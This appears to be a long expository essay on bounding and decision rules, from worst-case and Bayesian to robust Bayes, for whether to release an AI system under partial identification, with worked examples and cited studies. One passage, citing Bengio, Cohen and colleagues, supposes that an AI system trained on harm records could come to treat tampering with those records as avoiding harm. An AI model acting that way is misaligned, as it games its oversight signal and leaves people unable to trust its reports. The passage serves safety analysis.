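The trial still gives the exact difference in errors between the judge with the recommendation and the judge without it, even though the number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown. Because cases were assigned at random, the share of people who would behave well if released is the same in both groups. Some of these people were released, and their good behaviour was recorded. The rest had to post cash bail unnecessarily, and nobody can identify them. If showing the recommendation raises the share who are released and behave well by 2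 percentage points, it must lower the share who post cash bail unnecessarily by 2 points.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so it can only bound the algorithm's performance. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) traces the width of the resulting range to the cases in which the judge required bail and the algorithm would have released the person. In each of these cases, either the judge or the algorithm was wrong, but nobody knows which. The range for the difference between their error rates is therefore twice as wide as the share of such cases. In the half of the trial where the judge saw no recommendation, 9.4% of decisions were of this kind, so that half alone gives a range about 19 percentage points wide.

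Using both halves narrows the bounds. Because of the random assignment, the people the algorithm would release are alike in the two halves. The researchers may identify more of those who behave well in one half and more of those who don't in the other, so they can use the larger figure for each kind of behavior.

The method needs one assumption that randomisation can't fully guarantee. The arrested person must respond only to the judge's decision, not to whether the judge saw a recommendation. The assumption could fail if judges told people about their scores.

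Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's error rate when the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judge and the algorithm disagreed in about 30% of cases, mostly because the algorithm was harsher, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The algorithm deciding alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. For new violent crime, its overall error rate was higher than the judge's throughout the range. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

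These are interim data from one county, and results for a simple scoring formula are weak evidence of how current AI systems would perform. The method matters more here because it settled a comparison with a fully automated system without anyone having to put that system in charge of real cases. An AI developer could run a trial in which a system advises people, then use the results to bound the effects of letting the same system act alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a policy that lets an algorithm overrule a judge only where even the unfavourable end of the range supports the algorithm.

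### Using a trial of an old model to judge a new one

Developers update models faster than anyone can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses results from a trial of earlier models to bound the effect of an untried one, assuming two forms of monotonicity.

- *Counterfactual correctness*: a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than an incorrect one would have.
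- *Performance monotonicity*: when two models make the same correct prediction, the model with the better record leads to an outcome at least as good. When both make the same incorrect prediction, the model with the better record leads to an outcome no better.

Performance monotonicity is an assumption about trust. Doctors who have seen a model do well are more likely to follow it, which helps the patient when the model is right and harms the patient when it is wrong.

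Suppose a hospital has run a trial of models that diagnose chest X-rays, and a new model correctly detects a patient's pneumonia. To find the lowest outcome the patient could have with the new model, the researchers look for a trialled model that made the same diagnosis but had a worse record with similar patients. The outcome with the new model should be at least as good as the average for similar patients who had that model. If there is no such model, they use one that made a wrong diagnosis, since the new model should do at least as well as that one. If there is neither, they use the lowest possible outcome. Averaging these values over all patients gives the lower bound, and the same procedure with the comparisons reversed gives the upper bound. An optional further assumption is that a model's record doesn't affect the outcome when its prediction is "neutral", such as raising no alert,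 because the doctor then has nothing to follow.

The method works best when somebody eventually learns the right answer for every person in the trial, and it requires that predictions do not change that answer. Diagnosis often meets both conditions, but an AI assistant that writes software or gives open-ended advice often meets neither, because many answers could be acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on data from the Dane County experiment. Their simulated judges required bail more often after an alert, and responded more strongly to more precise models. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, with higher scores for appearing in court and a small penalty for bail. They compared the method with one that two of the researchers had published in 2025, which did not use information about whether individual predictions were correct.

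| Simulated case | Range for the average outcome | Width | Width with the 2025 method | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk score as in the trial, many more alerts | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| New risk score after a trial of the old one | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| No trial of any model, few alerts | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
| No trial of any model, many alerts | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |
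| No trial, few alerts, some right answers missing | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.697 |

The range always contained the true value and was 27% to 67% narrower than with the older method. Most of the narrowing came from assuming counterfactual correctness. The range widened as the new model differed more from those people had already experienced, so evidence from old models is least informative about the most different new models. In one comparison, the trialled model raised alerts about 28.1% of people and the new one about 80.2%.

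The simulations show how much the assumptions narrow the range, but not whether real judges behave as assumed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their simulation is realistic. Counterfactual correctness could fail if, for example, doctors distrusted a model and did the opposite of what it recommended.

### When language models do the labelling

The running example treats the tested harm rate of 1% as known. In practice, someone has to label each output as harmful or harmless, and developers increasingly use language models for this. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study what can be inferred from such labels about the true share of harmful items, θ.

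Without further assumptions, the labels don't narrow the bounds on θ. Any pattern of labels could have come from models that label harmful and harmless items in the same way, in which case θ could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that harmful items are labelled harmful at least as often as harmless items doesn't help, because "at least as often" includes the case where the labels are uninformative. Asking more models or repeating the question doesn't help either. Language models share training data and methods and may all make the same mistake, although researchers often treat the errors of different labellers as independent.

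The range narrows once people check the labelling model against items whose true status they know. Let w be the share of all items that the model flags. Suppose the check shows that it flags at least a share a of harmful items and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. The flagged share must be at least aθ. It can't exceed θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which is what the model would flag if it caught every harmful item and wrongly flagged as many harmless ones as the check allows. Rearranging gives

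(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

where θ also has to lie between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them. It caught 79.5% of the toxic texts and cleared 87.1% of the others, which puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding two less accurate models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, did not narrow it. Analysts who recorded only how many models flagged each text, not which ones, would get a range of 34.8% to 73.1%. These models are old, but the formula also applies to new ones.

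For rare harms, the upper bound depends mostly on the share of harmful outputs the labelling model misses. Suppose the 1% in the running example came from a model that catches at least 80% of harmful outputs and clears at least 99% of harmless ones. The true harm rate in tested use would then be between 0 and 1.25%, and net welfare in the main case would be between −0.59 and 1.00. If the model might miss up to 90% of harmful outputs, the tested rate could be as high as 10%, and the lowest possible net welfare would fall to −1.20. The main case still uses 1% as the exact rate.

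### Testing an assumption

An assumption about things nobody has observed may still have consequences that researchers can check with a *falsification test*. To test counterfactual correctness, Zhang and colleagues compare people for whom one trialled model was right and another was wrong. If the assumption is true, those who had the correct model should do at least as well on average as those who had the incorrect one. If they do worse by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false.

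Passing a test proves much less about an assumption than failing it, because false assumptions can pass too. For example, correct predictions might harm a few patients but help many more, and the harm would not show in the average. The assumption must also hold for the new model, which was not in the trial.

The developer in the running example could test its bounded-variation assumption, under which the average harm rate in untested use is at most 6%. Suppose it builds new tests for a third of the untested use and finds harm in 25% of those cases. Even if the other two thirds were harmless, the average would be more than 8%, so the assumption would be false.

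Suppose instead that it finds harm in only 1%. The assumption has passed this test, but the filter still allows a harm rate of 50% in the remaining two thirds, which would put the average at about 34%. The new tests raise the lowest possible net welfare from −0.57 to −0.08, but they don't show that the 6% limit holds in the untested part.

Accuracy figures for labelling models can also be tested, by comparing what they imply. If one model's figures imply that at most 30% of items are harmful and another's imply at least 50%, at least one set is wrong, perhaps because the items have changed since people checked the models. This check can't detect errors with a single model that answers only yes or no, because the share it flags always lies within the range its accuracy figures imply. The assumption that data are missing at random is even harder to test. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician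 Roderick Little, a frequent collaborator of Rubin's, as saying that the observed data usually cannot show whether it holds.

### Whether AI can supply the assumptions

Since tests can't establish these assumptions, somebody has to judge which are believable in a given case. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems based on current machine learning will do this better than people. Their main evidence is how the field treats missing data. The published methods they found mostly fill the gaps with artificial values or drop incomplete records, and justify this by assuming the data are missing at random. None used weaker assumptions to produce a range. They also think that researchers trust too much in large numbers of variables and focus more on the quantity of data than its quality.

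Dominitz and Manski qualify this conclusion. They say that companies may have better, unpublished methods, and that it would be "foolhardy" to insist that a different form of intelligence could never find an approach that people cannot yet understand.

Dominitz and Manski's account of the field is open to challenge. Zhang and colleagues, who are computer scientists, use weak assumptions to bound the outcomes of a treatment nobody received, which Dominitz and Manski count as a missing-data problem. The 2025 method Zhang and colleagues improved on did the same. But people chose the assumptions in both cases, so this work does not show that an AI system could choose them.

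A bigger weakness is that common practice in machine learning is poor evidence of what an AI system can do. A language model can read the documentation of a filter, or the econometrics literature, and propose a value of δ with reasons. Dominitz and Manski did not give AI systems and econometricians the same problem and compare their proposals. Such a comparison would be better evidence for either side than a survey of methods.

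AI systems might also reduce the need for assumptions by collecting the missing data. They could imitate kinds of users that testers had overlooked, or label far more conversations than people have time to read. But Chen and colleagues show that a model's labels narrow the range only after people have measured its accuracy on items whose correct labels they already know.

Part of the sceptical case holds however capable the AI system is, because nobody can use data alone to distinguish two states of the world that would produce the same data. A more capable system could provide more information about the filter or the users and so justify a smaller δ, but people would still need a way to check that information. Checking is especially hard if the developer asks the model under evaluation how it will behave in untested use, because that behaviour is what is in doubt.

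## The case for deciding by the worst case

A developer who follows the worst-case rule withholds the system in the main case, because full release could lose 0.57 per use. The size of the possible gain makes no difference, so the developer would still withhold if the upper end of the range were 93 instead of 0.93. The developer would also withhold if the lower end were only just below zero, such as the −0.08 that remained after good results on a third of the untested use.

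### Nature as an opponent

Abraham Wald proposed the rule in a 1939 paper and later connected it to game theory. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a cautious player chooses the strategy whose worst result is least bad, because the opponent will try to bring about the worst. Wald treated a statistical decision as such a game, with Nature picking the true state. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, quotes Wald's admission that Nature can hardly wish to maximise anyone's losses. But Wald still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen. He recommended the rule for cases where the experimenter has no probabilities for the states.

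Some untested use will come from people looking for requests that get past the filter, and they may concentrate on whatever the testers missed. An AI developer therefore has some real opponents, which is a better reason to expect bad cases than Wald's experimenter had. But attackers control only their own requests, so they cannot make half of everybody's untested use harmful, as a net welfare of −0.57 would require.

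Leonard Savage suggested another defence in his 1951 review of Wald's book. According to Giocoli, he argued that one person can always turn their beliefs into probabilities, but that a group deciding together needs a rule like Wald's. Releasing an AI system affects many people with different beliefs, so the argument seems to apply. However, it supports minimax regret, because Savage measured loss against the best available action in each state. Under minimax regret, the developer in the main case would release the system.

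### Axioms for caution

Another way to defend a decision rule is to derive it from axioms, general conditions that reasonable choices might have to meet. Milnor (1951) studied several rules this way in *Games Against Nature*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) later published a very influential result in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*.

The argument starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red, and urn B has an unknown mix of black and red. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People often don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single set of probabilities can explain this. Preferring urn A when betting on black implies that black has a probability below 1/2 in urn B, and preferring it when betting on red implies that red does too,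 but the two probabilities must add to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set of probabilities and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose a person thinks urn B contains between 30 and 70 black balls. If utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $30 to that person, and a bet on urn A is worth $50. In the notation used for the other rules, with Π as the set of probability distributions, the rule is

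max over c of { min over π in Π of [ sum over s of π(s) · w(c, s) ] }

Most of the axioms behind this rule are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be consistent. Two of them set it apart:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever urn B contains. The mixture is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30.
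- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Standard expected-utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which leaves no room for the kind of hedging in the coin toss.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when, for some utility scale and some set of probability distributions, the person ranks options by their lowest expected welfare across the set. If the set contains every possible distribution over the states, the lowest expected welfare is the welfare in the worst state, and the rule becomes Wald's. If it contains only one distribution, the rule becomes the Bayesian one.

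Suppose the developer in the main case thinks the expected harm rate in untested use could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The lowest expected net welfare from release is then 0.93 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.18, so the developer releases the system. If the range were 10% to 35%, the lowest expected net welfare would be −0.12 and the developer would withhold it.

The theorem therefore supports caution but doesn't determine how much. The axioms allow a set of any size, so a developer who wants to withhold in the main case must defend including an expected rate above 31% in the set. Manski points out that such theorems are ways to interpret choices, not prescribe them. Someone who sees no advantage in the coin toss has no reason to accept uncertainty aversion.

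### Who has to show that a risk is acceptable

Precautionary arguments rest more on fairness than on a theory of preferences. In one common version, a party that wants to impose a risk on others bears the burden of proving that the risk is acceptable. The developer profits from a release, while some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the system. A single figure for net welfare hides this because one person's gain can cancel another's loss.

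The developer is also in the best position to reduce the uncertainty, since it can run new kinds of test and study the filter. It has a reason to do this work if doubt counts against release, but it may do better by not finding out if doubt counts in favour of release.

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much evidence is enough. The worst-case rule puts the burden on the developer and sets a very strict standard, requiring that release do no net harm in any state that remains possible. A regulator could keep the burden on the developer but ask only for evidence that release would probably do more good than harm.

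Medical research often places a similar burden on new treatments. Doctors keep an existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that a new one has the same average effect. The test limits the chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, usually to 5%. Manski objects that such tests treat the two possible errors unequally and ignore how much each would reduce welfare. A defender of precaution could accept the first point and say the inequality is deliberate, because wrongly releasing a system harms people who had no say. The second point is harder to answer, because a rule that ignores the size of the losses can let a very small possible harm block a very large benefit.

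### Why following the rule can mean ignoring evidence

Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts his complaint that, in some cases, a person who followed it would keep "behaving as though he were in complete ignorance" no matter how much relevant experimentation was done. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2026) that this happens in a large class of problems.

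Their decision maker chooses what share of a population will receive a new policy. The data are normally distributed, and even unlimited data might not reveal whether the policy is better than the status quo. Before seeing the data, the decision maker adopts a plan that assigns a share to every possible result. The plan's score in a given state of the world is its average welfare over the results that state could produce. The worst-case rule selects the plan whose lowest score across states is highest.

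With withholding set at zero, the score of a plan in state s is

U(s) × R(s)

where U(s) is the net welfare of full release in that state and R(s) is the average share the plan would release there. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In any state where release does net harm, U(s) is negative. R(s) cannot be below zero, so the plan's score is at most zero.
2. If at least one such state is possible, no plan can have a lowest score above zero.
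3. A plan to withhold whatever the data show scores exactly zero in every state, so no plan has a better worst case.

Plans that use the data usually do worse in the worst case, because a harmful system will sometimes get good test results by chance. Suppose releasing a system is worth −0.57 if it is harmful and 0.93 if it is good. Harmful systems pass a test 1% of the time and good ones pass it 99% of the time. Releasing only after a pass has an expected value of −0.0057 if the system is harmful and 0.92 if it is good. Never releasing, whatever the test result, has a value of zero in both cases. The worst-case rule therefore favors never releasing, even though the test is excellent and using it would risk very little.

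The decision maker also cannot reject that plan as dominated. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no plan in this setting dominates any other when there is a range of possible averages for which the data don't determine which choice is better.

Evidence can also fail to matter even when it has no sampling error. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, imagines a compulsory vote on whether to replace an existing policy with a proposed one, in which everyone votes for the option that is better for them. A planner knows people's welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not under the proposal. Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.5 and 90% vote for the proposal. Under the proposal, supporters would have welfare between 0.5 and 1 and opponents between 0 and 0.5, so average welfare would be between 0.45 and 0.95.

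The status quo's 0.5 lies inside that range, so a planner who follows the worst-case rule keeps the status quo. Even with 99% in favour, the lower end would be only 0.495. A vote shows which policy each person prefers but not by how much, so the supporters might gain almost nothing and the opponents might lose everything. Surveys that ask users which of two AI systems they prefer have the same limitation. The planner would need a different kind of evidence, such as how much each person expects to gain or lose.

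### Evidence that does change the choice

The Gaussian result depends on the fact that any test result could occur by chance in any state, so no finding can rule a state out. In the running example, sampling error is negligible, so test results do rule out states. If tests covered 82% of expected use instead of 70% and still found harm in 1%, the filter's guarantee would put the lower end above zero, and the developer would release under the worst-case rule. At the present coverage, the developer would also release if the filter stopped more than 69% of harmful outputs on any traffic.

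Real tests have sampling error, and developers usually handle it by dismissing states in which their results would have been very unlikely. This means accepting a small chance of releasing a harmful system, which the strict rule doesn't allow. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) shows how to build such a tolerance into the rule by scoring a plan by a quantile of welfare instead of the average. One such quantile is the level that welfare falls below in no more than 5% of possible test results.

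In the two-state example, a harmful system passes only 1% of the time, so a plan to release after a pass scores zero on this measure in the bad state. The plan now has the same worst case as never releasing and does much better in the good state. Its chance of wrongly releasing must stay below 5% in every harmful state, which makes it very similar to a medical researcher's hypothesis test.

A drawback of the rule is that it gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the list of states, because only the worst state on the list affects a decision to release or withhold. Critics can block a release by adding one credible state in which it does net harm, and a developer who wants to release has an incentive to leave that state out.

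### Harm thresholds

A *harm threshold* is a similar rule that lets a developer release a system if the upper bound on its harm is below a fixed limit. Both rules use the worst end of a range, but a threshold applies to harm alone, while the worst-case rule applies to benefits minus harms. In the running example, release breaks even at a harm rate of 10%, so a 10% threshold always gives the same answer as the worst-case rule. If the benefit changed, the break-even rate would change too, and the two rules could give different answers.

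| Upper bound on harm rate | Benefit per use | Lowest net welfare | Worst-case rule | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7% | 1 | −0.57 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 15.7% | 2 | 0.43 | Release | Withhold |
| 8% | 1 | 0.20 | Release | Release |
| 8% | 0.5 | −0.30 | Withhold | Release |

A threshold can account for noisy evidence by including how confident the developer must be of meeting it. If the limit were harm in 0.1% of requests, with 95% confidence, about 3,000 independent tests with no harm would meet it for the kinds of request tested. They would not meet it for all use, because the bound for untested kinds of request would not change.

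Thresholds therefore avoid the result about ignoring data, but somebody has to justify where the threshold is set. A regulator who applies the same threshold to a medical system and a toy treats their benefits as equal or irrelevant.

### When withholding has a worst case

So far, withholding has been worth zero in every state. Suppose instead that a cyberattack may be coming that would do harm equivalent to 1 unit per use, and that releasing the AI system would prevent it. Withholding could then be worth −1, while the worst result of release is still −0.57, so the worst-case rule now selects release.

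The rule selects withholding again if the developer measures every outcome relative to withholding. Withholding is then worth zero in every state, and the value of release rises by 1 unit in the states with an attack. The lowest value of release is still −0.57, in a state with no attack, so withholding has the better worst case. Both descriptions give the same difference between release and withholding in every state, but they lead to opposite decisions.

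Deciding by the worst case violates a condition that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call "bonus invariance", which requires that adding the same amount to every option in one state not change the choice. A defender of the rule could reject this condition by arguing that what matters is how badly off people might end up. The developer would then have to measure welfare in absolute terms and put a lower bound on the results of withholding the system, as well as of deploying it.

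This also limits the result about ignoring data. The proof by Montiel Olea and colleagues requires that the status quo's lowest possible welfare be the same across all states as across only those where the new policy is no better. In the cyberattack example, withholding is at its worst only when release would be better, so the proof does not apply. But they note that if both options could be arbitrarily bad, every plan typically has an equally bad worst case, and the rule gives no guidance.

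For an update to a system already in use, the alternative is to keep the old version, which may also have untested uses. If the new version's net welfare could range from −0.57 to 0.93, a developer following the worst-case rule would keep an old version with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 but replace one with a range of −0.8 to 0.1.

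## The case for Bayesian expected welfare

Under the Bayesian rule, the choice in the main case depends on the harm rate the developer expects in untested use. If the developer considers every rate from 0 to 50% equally likely, the expected rate is 25%. Full release then has an expected net welfare of 0.93 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.18, so the developer releases the system. A developer who expected a rate of 40% would calculate an expected net welfare of −0.27 and withhold the system.

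A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing data, and a *posterior* is the revised set afterwards. Only the prior's mean matters here, because net welfare falls linearly as the untested harm rate rises. A developer who was sure the rate was 25% would make the same choice as one who thought it was equally likely to be 0 or 50%. Partial release has no advantage, because if each use is worth 0.18 on average, the developer does best by allowing all of them.

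### Savage's axioms

The best-known argument for the rule comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage did not begin with probabilities. He imagined a person who ranks options, each of which leads to some outcome in every state of the world, and he listed conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet. Apart from some technical ones, they are:

- The person can compare any two options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
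- If two options have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them depends only on the other states. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
- How much the person values an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that anyone whose ranking meets all the conditions ranks options by expected utility, using a single set of probabilities that an observer could work out from their choices.

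The worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose a fire might destroy the system before its release date. The developer would then lose 1 unit per planned use, whatever it had decided. Release and withholding now have the same lowest welfare, −1, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. If the developer learns that there is no danger of fire, the rule selects withholding again, even though the fire has nothing to do with how harmful the system is.

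People who prefer the urn with known contents in Ellsberg's experiment also violate Savage's axioms, and many of them don't change their minds when somebody points this out. Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their weaker axioms to allow for such people. A more basic limitation is that the axioms require only that choices be consistent with each other. Manski notes that the probabilities in Savage's theory are constructed from hypothetical choices and need not have any relationship to reality. A developer could satisfy every axiom while being certain, without evidence, that untested use was harmless.

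### The probability behind a choice

Bayesians often argue that people can't avoid using probabilities by refusing to state them. In the main case, a developer who releases is acting as if the expected untested harm rate were below 31%, and one who withholds is acting as if it were above. Releasing to 62% of users makes sense only if the expected rate is exactly 31%, where releasing to any other share would be equally good. If the choice implies a probability, the developer might as well state it so that others can challenge it.

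A single choice, though, shows only whether the expected rate would have to be above or below 31%, and several choices together may not fit any probability. Suppose an insurer offers the developer a contract that costs 0.6 units per planned use and pays 3r, where r is the untested harm rate, which a later study will measure in any case. The contract is worth between −0.6 and 0.9 units per use. A developer who applied the worst-case rule to the release and the contract separately would refuse both. Refusing the release fits only an expected rate above 31%, and refusing the contract fits only one below 20%. Accepting both would have gained the developer 0.33 units per use whatever r turned out to be.

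A defender of the worst-case rule would consider the two offers together, see the certain gain and accept. So the example counts against people who make such decisions one at a time, as different departments of a company might well do. Someone who uses one set of probabilities for both decisions never turns down a certain gain in this way.

### Using evidence

A plan is *admissible* if no other plan dominates it. Wald showed that when the number of states is finite, every admissible plan is Bayesian, meaning that it has the highest expected welfare for some prior. Conversely, any plan that is best for a prior with a positive probability on every state is admissible. Anyone who wants to avoid dominated plans can therefore limit the search to Bayesian ones.

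In the earlier two-state example, the worst-case rule led to never releasing, even though the test was right 99% of the time. A Bayesian would release after a pass and withhold after a failure for any prior probability of harm between about 1.6% and 99.4%, so people with very different priors would still follow the same test.

Averaging over uncertainty can also do better than acting on a best guess. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) compared a Bayesian rule for setting interest rates with the common practice of treating estimates as exact. In simulations based on US data, the Bayesian rule had the lower expected loss in 95.1% to 99.9% of the plausible versions of the economy. The median expected regret of the common practice was almost eight times that of the Bayesian rule when policy took the public by surprise, and three times when the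 central bank announced it in advance. These results used a loss that grows with the square of the error. The loss in the running example does not curve this way, so a developer who treated the expected rate of 25% as exact would still make the Bayesian choice.

The argument from admissibility is weaker under partial identification. In the class of problems that Montiel Olea and colleagues studied, no plan dominates any other, so admissibility is no reason to prefer a Bayesian plan to any other, including never releasing the system.

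In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) note that someone with a single prior makes the same decision whether they choose a complete plan before the data arrive or wait for the data, update and then choose. This gives a Bayesian developer a further advantage, because it could publish its release conditions before testing and would have no reason to go back on them afterwards.

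### Beliefs that more tests cannot change

Let t be the harm rate in tested use and r the rate in untested use. A prior over both consists of beliefs about t, written π(t), and beliefs about r for each possible value of t, written π(r | t). The test results depend only on t. Bayes' rule therefore gives

π(t, r | data) = π(t | data) · π(r | t)

The data update the first factor but not the second. After a million tests the developer may know t almost perfectly, but π(r | t) is still the distribution the developer chose at the start.

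Tests can affect beliefs about r indirectly. A developer might expect untested use to be 10 percentage points more harmful than tested use. If tests then lower the estimate of t from 3% to 1%, the expected r falls from 13% to 11%. The 10-point difference would stay the same however many such tests were run. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls the general position "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a partially identified problem by starting with a proper prior, but some quantities will have identical priors and posteriors.

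*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from AI safety. One theory predicts when an AI system causes harm, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. An AI system that learned from the records could keep giving weight to the theory under which tampering with them counts as avoiding harm.

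This makes Bayesian results look more precise than the evidence allows. A developer who treats every r from 0 to 50% as equally likely could report a 95% chance that net welfare lies between −0.53 and 0.89, leaving out 2.5% at each end. That interval excludes values near −0.57 and 0.93 that no test has ruled out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples the usual Bayesian intervals exclude part of the estimated bounds, while standard confidence intervals extend slightly past them.

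There is also no neutral prior to fall back on, because two priors that both attempt to express ignorance can lead to opposite decisions. Without the filter's guarantee, r could be anything up to 100%. A developer who spreads probability evenly over that range expects a rate of 50%, calculates a net welfare of −0.57 for release, and withholds. Another developer, equally unsure, might not know even the order of magnitude of r, and so give equal probability to rates of 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The expected rate is then about 14% and the net welfare of release is 0.50, so this developer releases.

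How much this matters depends on the width of the bounds. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* explains that the posterior probability of values outside the bounds quickly falls towards zero as data accumulate, so the prior has a lasting influence only inside them. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some models of the economy, the prior supplied much of the information that seemed to come from the data. In its own study of oil markets, however, the bounds on the effects of a supply shock were narrow, and the prior made little difference.

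### Sets of priors

Robust Bayes is meant to let analysts learn from the data without committing to assumptions about what the data can't identify. The economists Giacomini and Kitagawa developed an influential version in 2021. As *SVARs with breaks* (2024) describes it, the analyst allows every distribution over the unidentified part instead of choosing a single prior for it. The result is a range of posterior means.

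In the main case, the range of posterior means for net welfare is [−0.57, 0.93], the same as the original bounds. The developer avoids an arbitrary prior but is no closer to a decision. The method helps more when the tested rate is uncertain, because the developer can use ordinary Bayesian updating for that rate. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) take a similar approach in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. They learn efficiently about what the data can reveal and minimise the largest loss or regret over what the data cannot reveal.

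A smaller set of priors can settle the choice. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* builds one from priors close to a benchmark. Suppose the developer puts 90% of the weight on a uniform prior over harm rates from 0 to 50% and allows the other 10% to take any form within that range. The expected untested harm rate then lies between 22.5% and 27.5%, and expected net welfare between 0.105 and 0.255, so every prior in the set favours release. The developer could leave up to 24% of the weight unspecified before any prior in the set favoured withholding. Reporting this figure lets readers who dislike the benchmark judge how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

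With more than one prior, the developer loses the guarantee that plans made in advance will still look best later. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example. A policy's effect in a study is either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and a signal shows which with an accuracy of, say, 90%. The effect in the target population is within 1 unit of the study effect. The decision maker also believes that the population effect is zero on average.

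Before the signal arrives, approving the policy whatever the signal shows has an expected value of zero under every prior in the set. After a bad signal, the most pessimistic prior is the one with large effects, −3 or +3, and the expected effect is −2.4. After a good signal, the most pessimistic prior is the one with small effects, −1 or +1, and the expected effect is 0.8. The average of these two worst cases is −0.8, which makes approval look clearly bad, even though no single prior in the set implies both figures.

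Lim concludes that people should apply a set of priors after seeing the data only if their doubts concern where the truth lies within the bounds, and if a belief about one set of bounds does not restrict beliefs about another. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full set meets both conditions, but the set in the example fails the second, because believing that the average is zero makes beliefs about one case restrict beliefs about the other.

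### Why a mixed choice can be best after the data

A Bayesian with one prior never needs to randomize. Expected welfare is linear in the share of people treated, so either treating everyone or treating no one is always at least as good as treating only some. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold for robust Bayes, where treating only some people can be better even once the data are in.

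They study a policy maker who has an estimate from one population and must choose a policy for another. Suppose the effect in the study population is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability, and the effect in the target population differs from it by at most 2. If the study effect is +1, the target effect is between −1 and 3. The policy maker considers every prior consistent with these assumptions and judges each action by its largest expected regret across those priors.

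If the study effect were +1, treating everyone would risk a regret of 1 and treating nobody a regret of 3. Treating 75% would limit the regret to 0.75 in either case. If the study effect were −1, the same reasoning would give 25%. The policy maker never learns the study effect for certain, but the best choice is still to treat 75% after a favourable result and 25% after an unfavourable one. If U and L are the upper and lower bounds for a study effect of +1, these shares are U/(U − L) and −L/(U − L).

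The mixed choice is best because the most damaging prior depends on the action. If a policy maker treats nearly everyone, the most damaging prior is the one in which the treatment does harm, and if they treat hardly anyone, it is the one in which the treatment would have helped. The same formula gave the 62% release in the main case. A policy maker who can only treat everyone or no one follows the sign of the result.

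Choosing a plan before seeing the data gives different answers. If the study is noisy, with a standard error above about 1.5 in this example, the single best plan is to treat everyone after a favourable result and no one otherwise. Chance errors already make the policy maker treat less than 75% of the time when the study effect is +1, so there is no need to randomise as well. With a more precise study, many plans tie for best, including many that involve randomising. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend neither version. They note that the after-the-data rule keeps splitting people even when the true study effect is very large, which looks like a defect.

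### Where probabilities of AI harm come from

Nobody has long-run frequencies for harms from new AI systems, so the probabilities have to come mostly from people's judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates, and cites the nuclear industry's reliance on it. In the paper's procedure, experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again.

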